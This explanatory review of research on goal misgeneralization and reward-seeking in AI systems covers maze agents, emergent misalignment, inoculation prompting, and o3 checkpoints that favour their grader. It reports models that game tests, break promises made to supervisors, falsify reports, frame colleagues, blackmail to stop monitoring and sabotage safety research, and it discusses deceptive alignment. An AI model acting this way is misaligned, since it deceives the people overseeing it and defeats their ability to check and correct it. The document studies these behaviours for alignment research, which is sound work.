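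To test what happens when the adversary is imperfect, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three small grid-world mazes: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. With a fixed mix of levels, the agents pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in the corner and keys mazes, or about 1% in the dish maze. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

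The regret-based methods usually still worked when distinguishing levels were rarer. In the corner maze, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most capable adversary could edit levels and had access to the exact best return in each. It succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

Weaker adversaries failed to find the ideal policy in two ways:

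- **They did not encounter the right levels.** One method could only replay levels that had already come up in the ordinary mix, so it had little to work with when distinguishing levels were very rare and nothing when they were absent. A version whose edits could create such levels succeeded even when the original mix contained none.
- **They underestimated regret.** Without the exact best return, the adversary used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level. If three chests are available but the agent has never opened more than two, an agent that opens two appears to have no regret. In the keys maze, this misled the level-editing method so badly that it did worse than ordinary training.

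The exact best returns came from an algorithm that solved each maze completely. Developers of a driverless car or a language model have no such algorithm, so they may find regret harder to estimate than it was in the keys maze.

### Shortcut learning and incomplete goals

Critics could say that this is ordinary shortcut learning under a grander name. A well-known image classifier learned to recognize wolves by the snow behind them, and the CoinRun agent learned to treat reaching the right-hand end of the level as success. Shah and colleagues largely accept the comparison and list the wolf classifier among their own examples. The causes appear to be the same, and the coin experiment can be explained without a special mechanism.

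The wolf classifier mislabels one picture at a time, but an agent can take many skilful steps towards a bad result, which is why following the bad guide was worse than moving at random. Developers who saw only a low score might also respond with more training in mathematics or navigation, even if the system still had that ability. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) separates ability from its use especially clearly. The researchers taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but cut it to zero when the same questions were labelled B. The model could still answer the questions, but training had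 selected Alice, who refused anything labelled B. Because the researchers built the refusals in, the experiment shows only that such a split is possible.

"Shortcut" is still the better word for some cases. Choosing option A is a one-step habit, and calling it a goal adds little. "Goal" is more useful for the CoinRun agent, which took different routes through different levels to reach the same outcome.

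A stronger objection is that the designers did not fully specify the goal. Training did not determine whether the agent in the second maze should pursue yellow things or lines, so going to the gem was wrong only if the designers privately meant lines. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If two goals have the same best policies throughout training but diverge badly elsewhere, a method that accepts any policy that is best in training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The same ambiguity prevents an observer from identifying a reward function from behaviour.

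The objection is right about the training data but not about the reward function. In CoinRun, the function gives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin wherever it lies, so it ranks the agent's options correctly in the new levels too. Training never used the reward for coins in other places because the coin was always in the same place, and moving it in some training levels would change that.

A system can learn a proxy even when its training data favours the intended goal, so missing information can't explain every case. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region, going straight to the corner sometimes missed it, but the mouse still relied on the corner. In the grid worlds, ordinary training failed even when several percent of the levels rewarded only the intended goal. In these cases, the proxy was easy to learn and earned nearly as much reward as the intended goal.

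With real products, it can be hard to tell whether the stated goal was wrong or the system learned a different one. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training contained few harmful requests and that it therefore learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, and they may have rewarded answers like this one. To choose the right fix, the developers would have to check which answers the raters had preferred.

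## How learned goals carry over to later training and other tasks

Each stage of a language model's training starts from a model that earlier stages have shaped. If one stage leaves the model pursuing a proxy, later training on a different goal might remove the proxy, leave it in place or change how the model learns the new goal. The effect of training history is easiest to study in small agents, because researchers can give the same network many different histories and compare the results.

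### Maze agents with two training stages

Brown and Young trained agents to find an object in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. There were 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They trained one agent on each object, then trained separate copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in total.

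To test an agent, the researchers put two objects in a maze and counted how often it reached each one first in 100 attempts. The test objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes, could form 276 pairs. These agents had only seen one object at a time before, so their training did not determine how they should choose between two.

Their choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent with the Elo system used for chess ratings, which predicts a choice from the difference between two scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure also covers 190 further agents, most of whose training mazes contained a second object that earned no reward. This consistency makes it possible to study how an agent's training history changed its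 preferences, though it does not by itself show that the agent contains a goal.

The agents usually preferred shape over colour, but this depended on which shape and colour they were trained on. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. Diamonds were less distinctive, and an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

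Preferences learned in the first stage of training persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded it for reaching either. When the two goals shared a feature, the first also affected what the agent learned from the second. Training on a red diamond and then a red cross strengthened the preference for red, but left a much weaker preference for crosses than training on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably, but order had no strong effect when the goals shared no features.

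### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, the latent variables w, and calculates how training would change them. An object's value is:

v = φ · Sw

Here φ is a list with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for every other feature. The saliency matrix S is a table of numbers that sets how readily training changes each feature's value and how much learning about one feature affects another. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching it is p = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)).

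The method then simulates each training stage by adjusting w in small steps to increase:

J = p + τ × h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards uncertainty, and τ sets its weight, so a larger τ represents an agent that pursues its training goal less reliably. The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 − τ × log(p / (1 − p)), and since log(p / (1 − p)) equals v, this is 1 − τv. Training therefore stops changing the value of the goal once it reaches 1/τ. Every step within a stage changes w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, so the result of training to that point is:

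new w = old w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

In this formula, v is the goal's value before the stage. The stage adds the amount by which v falls short of 1/τ and divides it among the features according to their saliency. The next stage starts from the resulting w.

A simplified example reproduces the main findings. Suppose 1/τ is 1.5, every feature starts at zero, and learning about one feature does not affect the others. Let red and diamond each have a strength of 4 and cross a strength of 8, close to the values Brown and Young fitted.

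| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond 0.75 each. A red cross therefore starts the second stage at 0.75, and that stage adds only another 0.75, with 0.25 going to red and 0.5 to cross. Diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, the red cross would have started at zero and gained the full 1.5, and reversing the order would have made no difference.

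The method resembles a 1972 model of animal conditioning that the psychologist Robert Rescorla helped develop. In that model, an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later played with the light, because the light already predicts the food.

To fit the method to real agents, Brown and Young adjusted S, τ and the starting value of w until the predictions matched the observed choices as closely as possible. These 57 numbers are the same for all 298 agents. The table gives the average KL divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes, where lower is better.

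| Method | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Both stages treated as simultaneous | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Random prediction | 0.368 | 0.378 |

When fitted to all agents, the method identified the object an agent reached more often in 87.7% of pairs that were not near-ties. Accuracy was 79.0% after Brown and Young removed the attempts in which an agent reached neither object. Ignoring the first stage made predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages made little difference to the overall fit. An agent's history therefore matters a great deal in these mazes, but the order of the stages matters mainly for particular pairs of goals.

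All the agents used the same type of network and the same training algorithm. Each training history had only one random start and at most two stages. The preference for shape is a known tendency of this type of image-processing network. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and it starts from a list of ten features. No comparable list exists for a language model, whose first training stage covers a large part of everything people have written.

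### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on about 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in many unrelated areas.

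Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the second dataset had the same answers as the harmful one, the code alone could not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request made the difference, because writing insecure code for a teacher does not imply bad intentions.

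A leading explanation is that language models learn many personas in pre-training. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes them as types of people, some helpful and honest, others careless or misleading. Training on insecure code could strengthen a persona that would write such code, along with that persona's other habits.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested this explanation on GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of text. They measured which of 2.1 million features became more active after training on bad advice, then took the features that increased most and added each one's direction to the model's activity as it wrote. One feature, which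 they named "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving inaccurate answers in one field, and it became misaligned in other fields. The reward did not describe a malicious character, so they suggest that training drew on something the model had already learned. The written reasoning of a version rewarded for insecure code sometimes described the model as having a "bad boy persona".

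Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four openly available models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time. In one model, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62% without any such training, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. However, only a fifth of the features they selected as likely candidates worked, and the strongest ones in another model produced different kinds of misalignment, including megalomania and rigid views about gender. A single "evil persona" is therefore probably too simple a description.

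To find out where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated them and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The format of an assistant answering a user, or something about machine-written phrasing, apparently matters in addition to the content.

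### Misalignment that later training hides

In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on 200 benign examples suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. This looks very different from the mazes, where early preferences survived 3 million steps of training on another goal. But Dubiński and colleagues found that some of the misalignment can survive benign training and show up only in situations that resemble the harmful data.

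Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. In standard tests, the model almost never gave a misaligned answer. When they asked it to format its answers as a string in the programming language Python, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

Mixing the two kinds of data in a single stage left far more misalignment. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison and the rest harmless. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

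Brown and Young's method cannot describe the kind of persistence seen in the fishing result, because the method gives each feature the same value in every context, while a language model can learn different behaviour for different contexts. If a model shows no bad behaviour on general questions, developers can therefore tell little about how it will answer when the subject or format resembles bad examples in its training data.

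### Inoculation prompting

Reward hacking can lead to the same broad misalignment. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to exploit the company's own coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. They prevented much of this with inoculation prompting, telling a model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable there so that the behaviour does not spread to other contexts. The model still learns to exploit the tests, but it does so with permission, much as Betley's model wrote insecure code for a teacher, so the exploit no longer suggests a bad character.

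Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this result in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which an honest solution would fail. The model could still pass by making the program exit before the tests ran or by copying in the expected outputs, and its instructions contained hints about such exploits. They trained the model with GRPO until it used exploits in almost every attempt.

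They then measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour, and two from scenarios in which the model could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Models that had learned to exploit the tests scored higher than models trained on a version of the tasks without loopholes. When the training instructions added that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models still learned the exploits but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned them.

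This method requires control over the instructions in every later training run. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to give the model the same message beforehand through synthetic document finetuning, which changes a model's beliefs by training it further on artificial documents that state or imply the new ones. They generated about 56,000 documents describing a world in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. One is a fictional magazine article, dated 2035, that traces this discovery back to OpenAI's circling boat.

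After learning to exploit the tests, the models trained on the documents were more misaligned than those that had received no inoculation. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them. This happened even though the documents appeared to work. The model described reward hacking favourably when asked directly, applied the idea to related tasks, defended it in debates and judged its own exploits more favourably than the original model did.

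Some of this gap existed before reinforcement learning began. The documents alone raised the score on the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, and Jose and Stastny are not sure why. They therefore recalculated the averages without it:

| Average without the blackmail scenario | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to exploit the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 |
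| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

The document-trained models still became more misaligned, and their increase was about four times as large. Training them on tasks without loopholes raised their score only to 0.334, so most of the increase seems to come from learning the exploits.

Jose and Stastny's explanation is that the documents had to override an association between reward hacking and bad character that the model had already learned in pre-training. To check whether documents could influence later learning at all, they wrote another 19,000 linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an action's outcomes determine whether it is right. The original model did not strongly associate the two. A model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often after it learned to exploit tests, but neither training on the documents nor learning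 the exploits had this effect alone.

This comparison shows that documents can affect later learning, but it does not prove that the difficulty is overriding an old association, because the two sets of documents also differed in subject and length. The inoculating documents may have activated the model's concept of misalignment whenever it exploited a test, which would explain why they made matters worse instead of merely failing. Jose and Stastny tested one model, and their documents contained only 200 million tokens, compared with the trillions in pre-training. A larger or more specific set might work better.

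Inoculation through instructions also has limits. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models gave misaligned answers when told to be truth-seeking, but the original model did not. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. Repeating that instruction later produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Reinforcement learning is closer to training on self-written answers, because models learn from their own attempts. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models may therefore have less hidden misalignment than models fine-tuned on other models' answers.

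### Why inoculation did not help in another study

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting. They trained Olmo-7B on programming contests with three known exploits, using six versions of the instructions. Some forbade exploits, some permitted them and others were neutral. The model learned the exploits under all six. On two of the four tests, misalignment was highest under versions that were expected to reduce it.

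One likely reason is that there was little misalignment to prevent. In a similar run without inoculation, Olmo-7B framed its colleague in 18% of attempts but gave misaligned responses in no more than 3.5% on any other test. Golechha and colleagues also trained only one model with each version of the instructions. Jose and Stastny's five runs without inoculation ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 under identical conditions, so a single run could easily be misleading about whether inoculation helped. When a reader asked about the result, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions.

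The models may also differ in how strongly they associate reward hacking with wrongdoing. Golechha and colleagues suggest that this association might be weaker in less capable open models than in Anthropic's. If so, learning an exploit would be little evidence of a model's character, and permission to use it would change nothing. This would fit Jose and Stastny's account, in which inoculation works by breaking the association. But neither team measured the association in its model before training.

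Golechha and colleagues' training and scoring methods could also have hidden an effect. They ran the inoculation test with a KL penalty, and their later runs suggested that models become more misaligned without one. They replaced the original judges with a stricter one that flagged only clear signs of harmful intent, whereas several of Jose and Stastny's scores counted milder problems.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov give a reason to doubt that the penalty is the whole explanation. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 without such a penalty on a much wider range of exploitable tasks. Both models became frequent reward hackers, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. Neither became broadly misaligned, even when the researchers did the reverse of inoculation and forbade exploits in the strongest terms partway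 through training.

Both models could develop emergent misalignment, since they did so when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on examples like Betley's. One possible explanation is that models facing many different exploits learn a set of separate tricks instead of a single trait that they connect with a character. Another is that these models lacked information about reward hacking. They discovered the exploits for themselves, while the other teams described the exploits to their models in instructions or documents. Golechha and colleagues saw their highest overall rates of misalignment in Olmo-7B models that had first trained on documents about the exploits, although a comparison model that could not use exploits also became slightly more misaligned. Jose and Stastny's documents had a similar effect even though they presented reward hacking as good.

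## Learning to satisfy the grader

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a language model's tendency toward reward-seeking, which means forming beliefs about what its grader will check and reward, and choosing actions based on them. The boat agent in CoastRunners did not do this. It repeated movements that had earned points, and telling it that the scoring had changed would not have affected its behavior.

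*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses "reward-seeking" to cover trying to satisfy test graders and deployment monitors as well as training graders. It treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the situation. The same model might reason about graders in programming tasks but hardly at all in ordinary conversation.

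### Why more varied training may not remove it

Suppose designers want working code and the grader runs a set of tests. One model's learned objective is to produce working code, and another's is to produce whatever the grader accepts. As long as the grader accepts all working code and nothing else, both models earn the same reward, and the designers can't tell them apart from their outputs.

Moving the coin in some levels taught the CoinRun agent to collect it. Varying the training tasks is less effective against a model that learns to satisfy its grader, because every new task also comes with a grader, and a model that predicts the grader correctly gets full reward. Minimax regret training would not help, because such a model has zero regret in any level where the reward is correct.

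During training, the two models earn different rewards only on tasks where the grader makes a mistake. If the grader wrongly rejects honest solutions to 3 tasks in 100, the model that aims for working code earns an average reward of 0.97, while the reward-seeker can average 1, so training favours the reward-seeker.

A reward-seeker can also misjudge the grader and lose reward, but training may then correct only its belief about the grader and leave the habit of following graders intact. The same could happen when developers penalize a particular kind of misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which training against covert misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

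Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes keeping a better grader out of training and using it only for testing. A model that scores well with the training grader but badly with the better one has learned something unintended, though not necessarily reward-seeking. Once developers train the model on the better grader's scores, they can no longer use that grader as a separate check.

### Reward as an end or as a means

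A model might pursue a high score for its own sake, or it might pursue some other goal and score well to keep training from changing that goal. The second case is central to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect a hidden objective. Both kinds of model do what they believe the grader rewards while it is evaluating them and its scores have consequences, so Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish them. They could behave very differently once the grader's scores no longer affect them.

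Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the control of AI systems, gives a reason to expect the first kind. Both have a single goal that applies in every situation, which training may favour for its simplicity. But a model with a hidden goal also needs reasoning to the effect that it should seek reward only while that serves the goal. If training never uses the second half of that reasoning, it may wither away. The argument is speculative, and it applies equally well to some motives that are not quite reward-seeking. For example, a model might pursue only the reward that follows its current action:

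G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. Language models usually get one reward at the end of a task. With γ = 1, G_t is then the same at every step and equals the reward for the whole task, so a model that pursues G_t behaves like one that pursues the task's reward. A model might instead pursue whatever gets it deployed, even if that earns it less reward.

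An "honest test" could in principle separate the two main kinds. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control over its own training on an isolated computer. A model that cares only about its current reward would set the reward to the maximum, while one with a longer-term goal would hold back because it would see that maximizing the reward might prevent its deployment. The test works only if the model believes the offer. According to *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the o3 model discussed below responds to nearly anything related to reward with long, nested guesses about what the testers want it to think, and these guesses can be interpreted in almost any way.

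### Reasoning about graders in current models

Much of the evidence comes from a training run in OpenAI's o3 family of reasoning models. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. OpenAI found that, over some of this training, the model reasoned more about how its tasks were graded or overseen, which OpenAI calls metagaming. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. The Apollo Research talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reported that signs that the model was aware of being tested rose from 2% at an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to 20.6% at a late one.

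A model can reason about its grader without letting that reasoning affect what it does. One of the metagaming researchers, defending their work on the page of a critical post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, quotes their line that "Metagaming does not in itself cause harm". In other cases the reasoning clearly guides the action. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by Højmark's team, describes a request for a random odd number, accompanied by a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The late checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

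On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the early and late checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. With command-line access, they searched for grading scripts or answer keys in about a quarter to a third of attempts.

Other developers' models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness in a later Claude model, the model's reward fell, but the changes were mostly in style and presentation, with no egregious increase in misbehaviour, according to passages from Anthropic's report quoted in the discussion under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the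 forum version of the study. In May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* described current models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembling an effort to do well in training and tests.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether its beliefs about the grader affect its actions. The model can act on such a belief without stating it, or mention the grader and then act for another reason. Højmark and colleagues therefore asked whether a model would have acted differently if it had believed something else about the grader.

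### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Their method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, trains a model on artificial documents to change what it believes, as Jose and Stastny did for inoculation. In the documents, the grader and another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefer different options when neither option is better. For example, a Python program can build a list with a for-loop, which adds items one at a time, or with a comprehension, which does the same job in a single expression.

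1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another in which OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops. A language model turns each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and papers.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model under study on both sets of documents.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences exchanged, so that the grader rewards for-loops and the leadership insists on comprehensions.
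4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two rates:

gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when the grader prefers for-loops

A model that always followed the grader would score 100 points (100% − 0%), and one that always followed the leadership would score −100. A model that favored comprehensions regardless of either would use them equally often in both copies and score 0.

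The documents describe each authority's preferences but never show an AI system acting on them, because the model might copy the example. The researchers also matched the amount of text about each authority to within about 500 tokens in 10 million. In an earlier experiment on reward hacking, Anthropic had also trained models on two opposed sets of documents, but one set was about 60% larger than the other.

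Giving two authorities opposing preferences solves a problem that spoiled the team's first attempts. If a model reads only that graders reward comprehensions, it may infer that users like them too and write them to please users. In one early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European Union regulation on coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must want compliance with the regulation and changed its code to comply.

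When averaging over several tasks, the researchers usually compare log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)), instead of rates. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, and a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. Without this adjustment, the gap could only be small for a model that already used comprehensions nearly all the time.

### Why the prompt is a poor place for the belief

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be much easier. But a model may not believe an odd claim, such as that a company's leadership forbids list comprehensions, and a capable one may recognize the conflict as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. On one such prompt, GPT-5.5 considered whether the grader's preference was a "trap". When the user's message stated the conflict, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over the leadership by 19 points and over users by 40. After the researchers added a one-line label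 that makes models think about a task's hidden purpose, it instead favoured the leadership over the grader by 9 points and users over the grader by 5.

The two methods also give different results for o3. With preferences stated in the prompt, the late checkpoint did not consistently follow the grader more than the early one, and under some arrangements it followed it less. With trained-in beliefs, it followed the grader more. Højmark and colleagues trust the second result, partly because they expected reward-seeking to grow with reinforcement learning. That reason is somewhat circular, and the prompt method had passed a basic check by detecting preferences that the researchers planted in the model's instructions. Their better argument is that prompt results change with the wording and placement of the conflict. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which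 would shrink its gaps whatever its goal.

### Results on the o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from the o3 run, using three choices of coding style and all six pairings of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They fine-tuned two models for each combination, or 36 per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint against each of the other three authorities.

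They then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. In the test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming job, but to get access rights for the job, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and then broke it.

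| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before any fine-tuning, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty and promises makes any model more careful about them. Both copies read such text, so the gap between their rates is more informative than either rate alone.

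In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was unusually clear, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counts a broken commitment as a failure even if the task gets done. It considered reporting that it could not finish, but reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail. It then made the promise and broke it. In a second test, the model could falsify a report to regulators. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

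### Checking the measure on models with known preferences

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose preferences they had chosen, because nobody knows in advance what an o3 checkpoint is pursuing. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. For example, when the grader's preference opposed that of users, the version trained to please graders had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour.

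On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training shifted this version towards users on all four sets, but on these three the shift was too small to reverse the preference. The method therefore detected the direction of the change. These models are a fairly easy test, however, because their training examples stated explicitly whom the model should please. A preference that emerges from reinforcement learning may be less clear-cut.

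Two models from Redwood Research provided a harder test. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, with reinforcement learning on programming tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. Such a model might have learned only that trick, without any general tendency to follow graders. But its preferences about coding style had changed as well:

| Average gap in favour of the grader | Original model | After training to reward hack |
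|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions on the short Python problems, averaged over the three rival authorities. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that both models had learned something broader than the exploit. The measurements agree with Redwood's earlier impression that its gpt-oss-120b model had internalized the training more than its Kimi model. The effect was less consistent elsewhere. On the broken-promise task, Kimi's gaps were small or negative, partly because it almost never used one of the coding styles.

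### Obedience, memory and other explanations

A general increase in obedience to any authority its documents describe does not explain the late o3 checkpoint's result. If it did, the gaps between users, the leadership and EU law should have widened too, but they changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues put the probability that the average gap grew at 1.000 (to three decimal places) for every pairing with the grader, and at 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98 for the others.

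A model could still treat the grader as the best guide to what its developers want. A comment in *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* says that the model often seems to convince itself that the developers intended a misaligned action. The documents about the leadership should make this harder, because they say outright that the developers want the opposite, but only if the models remember them. When asked directly, the o3 checkpoints usually knew both authorities' preferences, yet while programming they wrote about the grader's preference and almost never about anyone else's. In some of these tasks, a model may have followed the grader without noticing any conflict. The promise transcript shows that it sometimes did notice one, but doesn't show how often.

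Better recall of the documents could also explain part of the trend. On ten of the tasks, among the responses with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned preferences from the documents rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the gap in favour of the grader still grew. But at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on any of those ten tasks qualified, so the comparison uses few responses and covers only seven or eight tasks.

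A model writing code may also be more likely to consider graders than company leaders or European law. Højmark and colleagues suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, which is just as closely tied to programming, but have not yet done so.

### How far the results reach

The trend varies by task, and the researchers do not know why. The gap grew clearly on short Python problems and on the coding style of the broken-promise task. On a set of programming tasks involving ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank, with a 17% chance that it grew. On longer programming exercises, the evidence for growth was weak for all three pairings. Most of the tasks were short and simple compared with the work companies now give AI agents.

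All the evidence of growth comes from one training run, and OpenAI did not release these checkpoints as products. Safety training might reduce reward-seeking or only hide it. The original gpt-oss-120b was released with safety training and still had a gap of 33 points, so such training does not always remove the lean towards the grader.

The method also depends on models believing the documents. The researchers used language models to search about 80,000 responses for signs of doubt and checked the most suspicious ones by hand. They found one case, a response from a reward-hacking model that suggested the grading information might be a "red herring". This search cannot find doubts that a model does not write down. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers expected that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which could notice that the claims conflict with everything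 else they have learned.

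## Whether a trained system contains an objective at all

The late o3 checkpoint behaved as though it wanted to satisfy its grader, and changing its beliefs about the grader changed what it did. A goal inside the model could explain this, but so could many separate habits that tend to favour graders.

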